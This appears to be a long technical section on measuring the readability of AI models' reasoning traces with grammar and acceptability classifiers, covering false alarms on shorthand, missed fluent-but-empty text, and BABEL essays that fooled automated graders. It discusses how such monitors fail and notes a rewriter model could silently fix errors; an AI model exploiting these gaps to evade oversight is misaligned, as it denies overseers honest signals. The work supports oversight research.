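Scoring a trace by its lowest-scoring sentence avoids dilution, since one garbled sentence lowers the score of the whole trace. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines this rule for process reward models, along with the average and the score of the last step. Golovneva and colleagues take the worst case in their test for contradictions, on the grounds that a contradiction anywhere means the whole argument has failed. That reason is weaker for grammar scores, because a clumsy sentence seldom makes an argument fail.

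The larger problem is false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives low scores to 5% of clean sentences, and that these mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that a clean trace of n sentences contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^n

For 200 sentences this is 99.996%, so almost every clean trace would look damaged. To limit false alarms to 5% of clean traces of this length, the classifier could wrongly reject only about one clean sentence in 3,900. The best Russian classifier that Mikhailov and colleagues tested rejected 8.5% of acceptable sentences, about one in twelve.

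Under this formula, the lowest score also depends on the length of the trace. The shortest average trace in the study by Roytburg and colleagues was 686 tokens, or roughly 24 sentences, and a clean trace of that length would contain a false alarm 71% of the time. If training doubled the length of a model's traces without changing the quality of its sentences, the lowest score would tend to fall.

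In real traces, false alarms probably cluster, because a model that uses shorthand once is likely to use it again. More clean traces would then avoid a false alarm than the formula predicts. A compromise between the average and the lowest score is to average every run of ten consecutive sentences and report the lowest average. Ten garbled sentences in a row would bring this down to 0.05, while one isolated false alarm would have little effect. But a long passage of readable shorthand would also lower it, as would anything else that the classifier consistently scores too low.

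### Most flags can be wrong

Instead of relying on a single score, a developer could have people read the sentences that the classifier flags. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common real damage is. Suppose 2% of sentences are degraded, and the classifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the clean ones. Of 1,000 sentences, 20 are degraded and 16 of them get a flag, but so do 98 of the 980 clean sentences. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

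16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

About one in seven flagged sentences would actually be degraded. For half the flags to be correct, the developer would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6% without reducing recall.

The same classifier would do much better on a test set in which half the sentences were degraded, with 89% of its flags correct. Precision on such a test set is a poor guide to precision on traces where damage is rare.

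### The order of the sentences

When the classifier scores each sentence alone, the average for a trace of n sentences is:

Score = [p(s₁) + p(s₂) + … + p(sₙ)] / n

Here p(s₁) is the probability for the first sentence, and so on. Numbers have the same sum in any order, so rearranging the sentences cannot change the score. This is true for any classifier, provided the splitter still finds the same sentences. It is also true of the lowest score, the product, the geometric mean and the share of flagged sentences. The score of the last step can change only if a different sentence comes last.

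The pen problem shows how this affects a reader. The scores below are invented for illustration, and a sentence is flagged if it scores below 0.5.

| Version | Sentence scores | Average | Lowest | Flagged | Followable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prose | 0.97, 0.96, 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Full prose, sentences reversed | 0.93, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 of 3 | With effort |
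| Telegraphic | 0.40, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Garbled | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 of 1 | No |
| Well-formed but empty | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0 of 3 | No |

Shuffling the sentences in a trace doesn't change their average score. But while a reader can put three reversed sentences back in order, they would have little hope of doing so with 200 shuffled ones. Replacing a sentence about pens with one about trains doesn't change the average either, if the two have the same score.

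Changing the aggregation rule does not help with the empty version either, because its sentences score about as high as those of the full prose. But if a real classifier scored shorthand well above garbled text, as in these invented numbers, a threshold of 0.2 would flag the garbled version and not the telegraphic one.

Detecting steps that are out of order requires a score that takes earlier text into account. One of Golovneva and colleagues' perplexity measures does this by predicting each word from all the steps before it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, adapted the test that Roytburg and colleagues used. They cut each trace off at ten points and had three small language models guess the writer's final answer from each portion alone, without seeing the question. Moving a step changes which portions contain it, so it can change the result, but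 the method needs thirty guesses per trace.

### The share of flagged sentences

The share of flagged sentences is easier to interpret than an average probability, and unlike the lowest score, it does not tend to rise or fall as traces get longer. It still overstates rare damage; in the example where 2% of sentences are degraded, the classifier flags 11.4%.

If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for language models that grade other models' output, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind because the raw share is biased. Let p be the flagged share, q₁ the share of degraded sentences that the classifier flags, and q₀ the share of clean sentences that it passes. The estimated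 share of degraded sentences is:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With p = 0.114, q₀ = 0.90 and q₁ = 0.80, this gives 0.014 / 0.70, or 2%, which is correct. But when damage is rare, a small error in q₀ has a large effect on the estimate. If the classifier passes 89% of clean sentences in these traces, it flags 12.4% of all sentences, and the formula gives 3.4%. If it passes 92%, the estimate is negative.

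Measuring q₀ precisely enough takes a lot of labelling. With 500 clean sentences, the standard error of a 10% false-alarm rate is about 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.70 gives an error of 1.9 points in the estimate, almost as large as the 2% the developer is trying to measure.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes two further limits, both found with an automatic judge of conversations between customers and AI agents. When the judge flagged nothing, the formula had nothing to correct. The corrected figures were also only rough, because the study measured the judge's recall on types of fault, while the flags applied to single turns of conversation. A developer who applied error rates from CoLA sentences to paragraphs of a trace would create the same kind of mismatch.

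### Comparison with an earlier checkpoint

A developer may care less about the exact share of degraded sentences than about whether training is increasing it. This suggests running the same pipeline on an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from a previous stage of training, and comparing the two on the same problems. Quirks of the splitter and the classifier that affect both checkpoints equally then cancel out. The change in the flagged share is:

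Change in p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × change in θ

If the degraded share rises from 2% to 6%, the flagged share rises from 11.4% to 14.2%. An increase this small is easy to miss in one trace but would be clear across thousands. Averaging over many traces also makes dilution less of a problem, since a fall of 0.045 in the mean score could be well outside the noise.

Comparing checkpoints on the same problems also avoids the need for a threshold that works on every dataset. Golovneva and colleagues found that their scores separated damaged from intact chains well within one dataset, but that thresholds did not transfer to others. For one score, a threshold of about 0.95, chosen on one dataset, would have marked almost every chain in another as damaged, including the intact ones.

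The errors cancel only if q₀ and q₁ stay the same, and training can change them. Suppose the degraded share stays at 2%, but the model becomes terser and the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 14%. The flagged share then rises from 11.4% to 15.3%, a bigger increase than tripling the degraded share would cause. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that correcting two models' scores with one set of error rates can introduce a systematic bias if the judge's accuracy differs between the models. Labeling a sample of sentences from each checkpoint solves this, but it costs more and brings back the uncertainty in q₀.

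Checkpoints can also differ in accuracy, and text that leads to right answers may read differently from text that leads to wrong ones. Sullivan and Koller controlled for this when they compared models trained by reinforcement learning with copies trained on worked solutions. They used the best checkpoint from each run, and also pairs of checkpoints with similar accuracy. For a Llama model, the reinforcement-learning traces were less useful to the guessing models by 0.24 on the summary measure for the best checkpoints and by 0.28 for the matched pairs, so the difference in accuracy did not explain the gap. A Gemma model showed a similar pattern, while a Qwen model showed almost no gap. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the only task was grade-school mathematics.

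Sullivan and Koller also had models guess from the traces of sibling models, which had the same starting point and training data but a different random seed. For Llama and Gemma, siblings trained by reinforcement learning were worse at this than siblings trained on worked solutions, which suggests that the models developed a different way of writing in each run. Error rates measured on one run may therefore not hold for the next, and a developer would need new labels for each run as well as for each checkpoint.

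## False alarms on telegraphic text that readers can follow

Headlines, diaries, recipes and clinical notes, which linguists call reduced registers, leave out words that standard written English requires, yet people read them without much trouble. The omissions follow regular patterns, so a reader who knows the pattern can put the words back. Readers may also be able to do this when a model writes "$2 each" for "Each group costs $2", and a low grammar score would then be a false alarm.

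### How readers restore missing words

Different registers leave out different words. Headline writers drop articles and forms of "be", so "Council to close library" stands for "The council is to close a library". Diarists drop "I", as in "Woke late, missed the train". Recipe writers drop objects, as in "Beat the eggs and pour into the pan", where readers know to pour the eggs. In a doctor's note, "No fever" means the patient has no fever.

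Most of the words missing from telegraphic text are articles, pronouns, linking verbs and prepositions, which a reader can usually infer from the grammar or the situation. A diary has one narrator, so "I" adds little. But a diarist who writes "Woke late" would still write "The alarm rang before I woke", because English writers rarely drop the subject of a subordinate clause. Garbled text doesn't follow regular patterns like these, so readers can't use them to work out what it means.

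Shorthand can still be ambiguous. "Police help dog bite victim" can be misread as saying that the police helped a dog bite someone, and changing the end to "a dog-bite victim" removes that reading. Headline readers pick the plausible meaning, much as a reader of the clipped pen trace checks "$2 each" against the question.

### What a detector would mark

The table below shows common omissions in lines that a model might write about the pen problem. The last column gives the error type that ERRANT, the program that sorts corrections into categories, would probably assign, ignoring changes in capitalization.

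| Missing words | Clipped line | Restored line | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | "Group costs $2." | "A group costs $2." | Missing determiner |
| Linking verb | "Four groups enough." | "Four groups are enough." | Missing verb |
| Subject | "Checked the total." | "I checked the total." | Missing pronoun |
| Object | "Take $2 and multiply by four." | "Take $2 and multiply it by four." | Missing pronoun |
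| Subject and verb | "$2 each." | "They cost $2 each." | Missing, "other" |

The telegraphic pen trace reads "12 pens = 4 groups. $2 each. So $8." A light correction would give "12 pens make 4 groups. They cost $2 each. So the total is $8." This takes three edits: replacing "=" with "make", adding "They cost" and adding "the total is". ERRANT would probably put all three in its "other" category, because each mixes different kinds of word or involves a symbol. So a detector might not report any missing articles or pronouns in this trace, even though those omissions are the textbook signs of shorthand.

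### False starts in transcribed speech

Transcribed speech keeps the speaker's false starts, so it is the closest human parallel to a trace that corrects itself mid-sentence, as in "Twelve pens make five groups, wait, no, four". Such corrections are common in traces. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, searched models' reasoning for frequently repeated phrases and found that many signal backtracking ("Wait, hold on") or checking ("let us verify").

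In *Grammatical error detection in transcriptions of spoken English*, Caines, Bentz and colleagues (2020) collected 1,108 corrected transcriptions of 383 recordings. Native English speakers and German-speaking learners of English talked for up to a minute about imagined business problems, such as where to open a shop. Online workers then made small corrections until each transcription sounded like something they would expect to hear or say.

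The workers made 18.9 edits per 100 words in the native speakers' transcriptions and 23.9 in the learners'. The gap is small partly because the workers also had to add full stops and capital letters to everyone's speech. But native speakers do say plenty that doesn't belong in written prose. Fillers such as "um" accounted for 7% of the edits to their transcriptions, and unnecessary words were more common there than in the learners' speech. The largest error category by far was ERRANT's "other". ERRANT was designed for writing, so it has no category for half-finished words or false starts.

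Caines and colleagues removed the fillers with a simple rule, then trained a detector on some of the recordings and tested it on others. Its precision was 0.488, so the workers had left alone about half the words it marked. A similar detector for learners' exam scripts had a precision of 0.650. The F0.5 scores were 0.405 for speech and 0.573 for exam scripts.

These figures do not isolate the effect of moving a tool from writing to speech, because the speech detector was trained on speech. The speech collection was small, at about 40,000 words. Adding learners' essays to the training data did not improve the best detector, though Caines and colleagues note that other studies, including *Automatic Grammatical Error Detection of Non-Native Spoken Learner English* (2019), did find gains with a 14-million-word collection of learners' writing. *TalkTag* (2026), which deals with transcribed speech,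 argues that existing tools' focus on single sentences of learners' writing limits how well they transfer to speech.

The marks the detector got credit for are a bigger worry for anyone scoring traces. False starts were labelled as errors in this data because workers had removed them, and the detector found unnecessary words more reliably in speech than in exam scripts. By the same standard, marking "five groups, wait, no" in the pen example would count as correct, although readers follow the correction easily. Better training on such labels would therefore produce more false alarms on traces that correct themselves.

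A grammar or acceptability score might also penalise the better traces. Zhao and colleagues found more recovery and verification phrases in traces with correct answers, and more repeated hedging and unresolved objections in traces with wrong ones. This is only a correlation, found on mathematics problems, and a correct trace may still be hard to follow. Still, a developer who treats every "wait" as a flaw would be penalising a habit that tends to accompany correct answers.

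### Web pages and journal articles

Detectors also have trouble with complete, competent prose that differs from their training data. Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020), in *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, took 13,574 sentences from randomly chosen websites and had two trained annotators make them grammatical with as few changes as possible. They then tested two leading correction systems trained on artificial errors and learners' writing. The table shows the results for the better system.

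| Text | Sentences with an error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' exam scripts | 67.8% | 55.1% | 41.6% |
| Learners' university essays | 75.8% | 45.0% | 29.0% |
| Informal answers on a web forum | 50.5% | 37.6% | 32.3% |
| Random web pages | about 25% | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| Journal articles, mostly physics and mathematics | 36.1% | 14.1% | 13.2% |

On web pages, four out of five edits were wrong by the annotators' standard. The figure for journal articles is even more discouraging, because many reasoning traces are probably closer in subject to published physics and mathematics than to a learner's exam essay.

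Much of the fall in precision occurs because errors are rare. When Flachs and colleagues changed the proportion of faulty sentences by adding or removing correct ones, precision changed a great deal. Precision also differed between kinds of text with the same proportion of faulty sentences, so unfamiliar writing caused some of the fall too.

Precision can give too gloomy a picture of a score based on the number of edits. If a text has E errors per 100 tokens, the number of wrong edits per 100 tokens is:

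Wrong edits = E × R × (1 − P) / P

Here P is precision and R is recall. With the error counts that Flachs and colleagues report, this gives about 3.7 wrong edits per 100 tokens for the exam scripts, 1.9 for the journal articles and 1.5 for the web pages. The system made fewer wrong edits per token on web pages than on exam scripts, but the rate of real errors fell even more sharply. A person reviewing the system's edits on web pages would waste most of their time, yet a score that counted edits would still rank web pages well above exam scripts, at about 1.8 edits per 100 tokens compared with 8.2.

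Clipped text may score worse. The telegraphic pen trace has 14 tokens, counting punctuation and dollar signs. If a system made all three corrections to it, the rate would be about 21 per 100 tokens, and the trace would look more than twice as bad as the exam scripts. This cannot be tested on Flachs and colleagues' examples, because they removed paragraphs with incomplete sentences before choosing them.

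They built another corrector that replaced a phrase whenever the language model GPT-2 gave an alternative a sufficiently higher probability. It changed "All types of work are callings to individuals" to "are called to individuals", which reduced the perplexity to about a third of its original value but altered the meaning. GPT-2's probabilities could not separate rare phrases from wrong ones. Most shorthand is rare in ordinary prose, so tools that rely on probability may also treat it as an error.

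### Second-language and dialect writing

Detectors work best on second-language writing, which supplied most of their training data. In experiments by Flachs and colleagues, the better system had an average F0.5 of 47.4 on learners' texts and 29.0 on other texts. But readers can still follow some sentences that contain real learner errors, such as "Twelve pens makes four group of three", which has two.

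Few errors in more polished text affect the meaning much. Flachs and colleagues roughly measured how far corrections changed the meaning of each sentence by comparing numerical representations of it before and after correction. Corrections to web pages and journal articles changed the meaning less than corrections to learners' writing did. An edit count gives a misplaced "of" as much weight as a missing "not", though only the missing "not" is likely to mislead a reader.

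Dialects can also cause false alarms. The grammar of African American English allows a speaker to leave out the linking verb, as in "She tired". A detector trained on standard English would probably mark a missing verb there, as it would in "Four groups enough". In both cases the mark shows only that the sentence departs from standard English.

### Correct answers from five-word steps

Models can also write telegraphic text on request. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to think step by step, using at most five words per step, and gave them a few handwritten examples. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and had 12 left. The full reasoning took six numbered steps, while the draft was "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

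The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models in 2024. The table gives their accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Answer only | Full reasoning | Short drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 53.3% | 95.4% | 91.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 64.6% | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 56.9% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
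| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 61.9% | 90.4% | 65.5% |

When the prompt included examples, drafts used about 80% fewer tokens than full reasoning and lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. On questions about sports, drafts scored higher than full reasoning, and Claude's average response fell from 189 tokens to 14. But without examples, Claude did little better with drafts than with no reasoning. Zoom's own model, with 2.3 billion parameters, scored 77.7% with full reasoning and 50.9% with drafts. Xu and colleagues suspect that models see little text like these drafts in training.

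The results show that a model can often answer correctly from its own shorthand. A low grammar score is a false alarm only if a person can also follow that shorthand, and the model's accuracy is a poor measure of this, as the rankings by Roytburg and colleagues showed.

The lollipop draft is easy to follow. It never defines x, but anyone who has read the question can work out that x is the number of lollipops Denny received. The line contains no English words, so an acceptability classifier would have almost nothing to score. But the researchers chose a simple problem to illustrate their method. On a harder problem, a five-word limit might remove more of what a reader needs.

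Researchers also disagree about whether compressed reasoning stays readable. Xu and colleagues describe their drafts as transparent, though they measured only accuracy, length and speed. Zhao and colleagues classify several methods that remove or rewrite parts of a trace as not interpretable, because steps are missing. To test readability directly, researchers could give people a question with either a draft or the full reasoning, insert a wrong step into some of each, and compare how often and how quickly readers find it. If readers did equally well with both, low grammar or acceptability scores for the drafts would be false alarms.

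### Who graded OpenAI's Olympiad proofs

Better evidence about human readers comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An experimental OpenAI model and a Google DeepMind model each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published its model's proofs, which are unusually terse. A reader quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* observed that most of the sentences are not grammatically complete, and compared them to the writing of a person who cares about the logic and not the form.

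The grading matters because a wrong step costs marks even if the conclusion is right. According to Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whose announcement appears in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and all agreed on the final scores. Scientific American also reports that three former medallists did the grading. The Olympiad's own graders did not award these marks, but they did grade Google's proofs, and the Olympiad's president reported that the graders found most of those proofs easy to follow.

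Official marking has safeguards that a private panel may lack. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that coordinators, who decide the marks, use confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and discuss cases with one another to stay consistent. It also complains that representatives of AI companies walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot, and advises scepticism about claims based on such checks. OpenAI's claim rests instead on the three medallists' assessments, but readers have only OpenAI's account of how they worked.

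People outside the company also read the proofs. In the discussion below the coordinator's post, one commenter checked the solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all of them to earn full marks, although OpenAI's fourth proof often went around in circles. Another found the solutions they had read complete but oddly worded. But Colin Fraser, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, found one of OpenAI's proofs "impenetrable", while Google's proof of the same problem was hard but possible to read.

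A low grammar score for these proofs would therefore be a false alarm for a former medallist but an accurate warning for Fraser. Whether readers can follow a text depends on what they know and how much time they have. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that Olympiad proofs take experts hours to grade, and odd wording presumably adds to that time. A developer who wants ordinary staff to monitor traces has reason to care about shorthand that only specialists can follow.

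Ernest Davis, also quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, considers Google's proofs smooth enough for a textbook, but likens OpenAI's to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. A grammar score would very probably favour Google's proofs, although both sets earned 35 points. Different people graded the two sets, so the scores are only imperfectly comparable. The proofs were also final answers, so they are evidence about terse mathematical writing in general and only indirectly about reasoning traces.

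### Retraining on labelled text

The most obvious remedy is to train the tool on the kind of text it will score. Flachs and colleagues trained their better system on another 4,729 sentences from websites, with corrections. Precision on web pages rose from 20.0% to 39.9%, and by the formula above, wrong edits fell from about 1.5 to 0.4 per 100 tokens. But recall fell from 20.3% to 15.2%, so the system found a quarter fewer of the real errors.

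That is a good trade if false alarms are the main concern, but the system's F0.5 score still only reached 30.0, compared with at least 40 on every set of learners' texts. The 300 labelled sentences that were nearly enough for the CoLA classifiers may be too few for a correction system, because it has to find the faulty words and supply the right ones, while a classifier outputs one label per sentence.

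The labels would be hard to produce consistently. When the two annotators marked whether web sentences contained an error, their kappa was 0.39 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Deciding whether a reader can follow a line of shorthand takes more judgement than applying familiar rules to ordinary prose, and the answer can depend on which problem the annotator has just read.

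Retraining could also hide a gradual decline in readability. Annotators who spend weeks with one model's traces may learn its private abbreviations and mark traces as followable that a new reader could not follow. If the developer collects new labels as training continues, annotators could become more lenient as the text gets harder to read. Using new annotators each time and having them relabel some traces from the earliest checkpoint would help detect this.

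### Ignoring chosen error types

It takes less work to keep the detector unchanged and discard the error flags that shorthand is likely to cause. Caines and colleagues did something like this when they deleted "um" and "er" by rule. For reasoning traces, a developer might ignore flags for missing articles, pronouns and linking verbs.

This would remove the marks from "Group costs $2" and "Checked the total", but the three edits to the telegraphic pen trace would probably remain, because they belong to "other". Ignoring "other" as well would hide too much, because a system that tried to repair the garbled pen trace would have to move and replace most of its words, and ERRANT would label many of those edits "other" too.

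The narrower categories are not entirely safe either. A missing determiner is usually "a" or "the", but it can also be "every", "some" or "no". If a proof contains "number in the set is even", the reader cannot tell whether this is true of one number or all of them, and the argument may depend on the difference. The developer would need to check which word the corrector inserted as well as the type of edit. Even then, a corrector that wrongly guessed "a" would make the omission look harmless.

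Acceptability classifiers do not offer this option, and the nearest equivalent is a lower threshold. A developer could check with little effort whether readable shorthand scores above garbled text by having people sort a few hundred low-scoring sentences into the two groups and comparing the scores.

### Expanding shorthand before scoring

A language model could instead rewrite the shorthand as full sentences for the tool to score. "12 pens = 4 groups. $2 each. So $8" might become "Twelve pens make four groups. Each group costs $2. The total is therefore $8." Both kinds of tool would then receive the sort of text they were built for.

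The rewriter may do the reasoning itself. If a trace consists of "12 pens. So $8.", a capable model that can see the question could easily add the four groups and the multiplication, and the expanded trace would then score well for steps the original never contained. The model might also correctly interpret a phrase such as "$2 each" that is ambiguous in the trace, or fix a wrong number without reporting the change. A high score would then reflect the rewriter's ability to solve the problem and write good English.

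Hiding the question from the rewriter would help, although a strong model can often guess it. A stricter method lets a program insert only words from a short list, such as articles, pronouns and forms of "be", and rejects any expansion that contains a number, operation or name missing from the original. These limits would leave some readable lines unexpanded, so some false alarms would remain. The rewriter could still turn scrambled words into a sensible sentence, which would hide the damage the score should detect.

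A developer can measure how much the rewriter conceals by damaging traces on purpose. If the rewriter restores a deleted line, such as the one about four groups, it is filling gaps. If it turns a sentence with shuffled words into a fluent one, it is repairing garbled text. The same test can compare rewriters, or different restrictions on one rewriter, before anyone uses scores on the expanded text to judge a model.

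### Shortening traces without clipping them

A developer who wants shorter traces can avoid some of these problems by keeping the sentences whole. Zhao and colleagues gave each model new tokens for phrases it used often, so that a phrase such as "Let me try" could take one token instead of three. This cut the number of tokens in a trace by an average of 8.1% and left the text in ordinary, grammatical English. A grammar score is computed from the text, so the new tokens should hardly affect it.

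The saving is small compared with the 20% to 73% they cite for methods that remove or rewrite reasoning. There is also some risk to accuracy. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy clearly fell in one, stayed within two percentage points in three, and was too uncertain to judge in the other eleven. The method does not help a model that has already learned to write in shorthand.

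## Misses on well-formed text that carries no argument

The empty pen trace ("The price is known. The total follows from these facts. The total is $8.") is a miss because it should score well but contains no argument. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms because few people check text that has scored well.

### Nonsense with good grammar

Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. Reversing the word order gives "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is just as meaningless and also ungrammatical. An error detector should find many errors in the reversed string and none in the original, although both are equally useless to a reader.

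An acceptability classifier is more likely to reject "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" than the empty pen trace, because something colorless cannot be green and ideas do not sleep. The pen trace contains no such clash of meaning. Even when sentences did have faults of meaning, the Russian classifier that Mikhailov and colleagues tested rejected only 37% of them.

### Sentences that people accept by mistake

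"More people have been to Russia than I have" is a harder case, because human readers often accept it and acceptability classifiers learn from human judgements. Linguists call such sentences comparative illusions. *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion* (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, 2018) reports two rating experiments on how strong the effect is and what causes it.

In the first, 64 native speakers of American English rated sentences from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable). The researchers mixed 48 test items with 144 unrelated sentences. A simplified illusion, "More girls ate pizza than the boy did", has no second number to compare with the number of girls, unlike its control, "More girls ate pizza than boys did".

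The researchers also varied other features, each to test an explanation of the effect. They replaced "more" with "fewer", spelled out the second verb phrase, and changed whether the boy could belong to the first group. None of these changes affected the illusions more than the controls, or in the direction the explanations predicted. The exception was whether one person could repeat the action, as with eating pizza but not graduating from high school. The second experiment, with 24 undergraduates, kept this feature and varied the subject after "than".

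| Average rating out of 7 | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 5.82 | 5.86 |
| All illusions | 3.33 | 4.62 |
| Illusions with a repeatable action | 3.62 | 4.97 |
| Illusions with a one-time action | 3.03 | 4.27 |

Wellwood and colleagues conclude that readers count occasions instead of people. "More girls ate pizza" can suggest that pizza was eaten on many occasions, and the boy may have eaten it several times too, so there seem to be two numbers to compare. The grammar does not allow this reading, but some readers don't notice. The statistical support is modest. The extra effect of repeatability on illusions had a p-value of 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.08 in the second, though three preliminary studies had shown the same pattern.

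The illusion works on some readers some of the time, so ratings varied widely around the averages. In the first experiment, participants gave the sentences most like the Russia example top marks nearly as often as bottom marks, but they largely agreed about the controls.

Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, report a stronger effect. Their 494 participants rated how natural each sentence sounded, and the researchers describe the illusions and controls as equally acceptable. The choice of control explains part of the difference. For "More students have been to Russia than I have", the control was "Many students have been to Russia more than I have", which is clumsy, and participants rated it below the other control, which ended in "than teachers have". Illusions ending in "than the teacher has" scored lower than that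 other control.

Zhang and colleagues argue that readers treat the sentence as a slightly damaged version of something sensible. If s is a sentence the writer may have intended and r is the one on the page, then:

p(s | r) ∝ p(s) × p(r | s)

Readers therefore favour meanings that people often want to express and could easily have worded as the sentence on the page. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found three common interpretations: people have been to Russia more often than I have, I am not the only person who has been there, and people have been there but I have not.

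This could matter in a reasoning trace. Suppose a model investigating a security breach writes "More users have logged in than the administrator has". One reader might conclude that the administrator logs in less often than other people, and another that the administrator has never logged in, yet both would believe they had followed the step.

### What a classifier can inherit

Whether a classifier learns to accept such sentences depends partly on who labelled its training data. Most labels in CoLA come from linguists who had time to think. When the Russia sentence appeared in a 1984 dissertation, its author marked it with an asterisk and a question mark, the signs for unacceptable and doubtful. Ordinary speakers judging quickly are more likely to accept such sentences. If half of all readers accept a sentence, a majority vote among five of them is equally likely to go either way, so two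 nearly identical sentences can get opposite labels.

The encoder's earlier training may also cause the same mistake, because learning to predict words could bias it toward sentences that resemble common ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated how easily a reader could arrive at a sensible meaning, using a language model's probabilities and people's minimal corrections of the illusions. These estimates helped predict the acceptability ratings even after the researchers controlled for other known influences.

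None of this shows that a CoLA classifier accepts comparative illusions. A developer could easily check by comparing its scores for the illusions and controls, since Wellwood and colleagues published all their test sentences. But rejecting every illusion would only address a problem within single sentences, and the classifier would still accept the empty pen trace.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

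Automated essay grading offers a test on whole texts. In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that generates a gibberish essay of about 500 words from up to three keywords. One essay on snow and holidays includes the question, "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting such essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for graduate school applicants. The site graded essays from 1 to 6 using e-rater, software from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Because e-rater favoured long essays, he made longer ones by interleaving paragraphs from two essays on the same keywords.

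All 38 scored essays received at least 4, and 16 received the top mark of 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator* also mentions an essay that received a 0 and a notice that it was too long to score accurately.

E-rater measures vocabulary, sentence variety, organisation and development as well as counting errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. According to Perelman, it estimated organisation and development from the number and length of an essay's parts, and gave higher scores for long and rare words. A BABEL essay could do well on all of these without making sense.

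An excerpt from one top-scoring essay contains the errors "a affirmation" and "enlightenmented", an invented verb form. E-rater either missed such errors or gave them little weight. Perelman cites studies from 2006 to 2010 in which ETS's classroom version of the software found only about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors.

BABEL is therefore indirect evidence about grammar scores for reasoning traces. An average acceptability score would not reward length, and a CoLA classifier might reject many BABEL sentences because their words clash as obviously as "colorless" and "green". The empty pen trace is a harder test because its words do not clash so obviously.

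Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the quality a grader cares about from the measurable feature used as a proxy for it. For students, the two tend to go together, because someone who has learned to write complex, correct sentences has usually also learned something about building an argument. A language model writes fluently before it is trained to reason, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that its text contains an argument.

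### A detector for one generator

ETS responded with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They collected BABEL essays and genuine ones for five writing tasks, and trained a classifier to tell them apart using features that e-rater already computed. The classifier labeled every essay correctly. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 76, or about one in 5,700. Human graders had already given all 76 the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score.

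The features that had earned BABEL essays high marks also contained the information needed to detect them, presumably because no student combines such rare vocabulary with the other characteristics of a BABEL essay. Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, lexical-semantic cohesion, which estimates how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. How well it separated BABEL essays from genuine ones varied with the task.

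The 2016 version of e-rater added an overall measure of grammaticality and a measure of discourse coherence based on transition words and chains of related words, but these did not solve the problem. Perelman examined ETS's published scores, which he describes as all being on the six-point scale. He reports that BABEL's nonsense essays still received 3s and 4s on the two graduate-school tasks, and that about three-quarters of those for a teaching test received 5s. On two tasks for learners of English, one set received mostly 4s and the other almost entirely 5s. Some scores were lower than under the previous version, but most were still respectable.

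Perelman objects that the detector addresses a problem that does not exist, because no student can use BABEL in an examination. Students can still memorise long words and pad their essays, and he doubts that the detector would catch them. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that BABEL is only one way of gaming a grader.

A developer could follow ETS's example by collecting empty traces from a model and training a classifier to recognise them. The classifier might do very well on other traces from that model. But BABEL's style stayed the same while ETS built its detector, whereas a model's style changes during training, so the classifier could soon miss the model's newer empty traces.

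The cohesion measure probably wouldn't catch the empty pen trace either. BABEL essays jump between unrelated ideas, but the empty trace stays on price and total and repeats a word, so it could score as more cohesive than a real solution.

### Traces that do not lead to the answer

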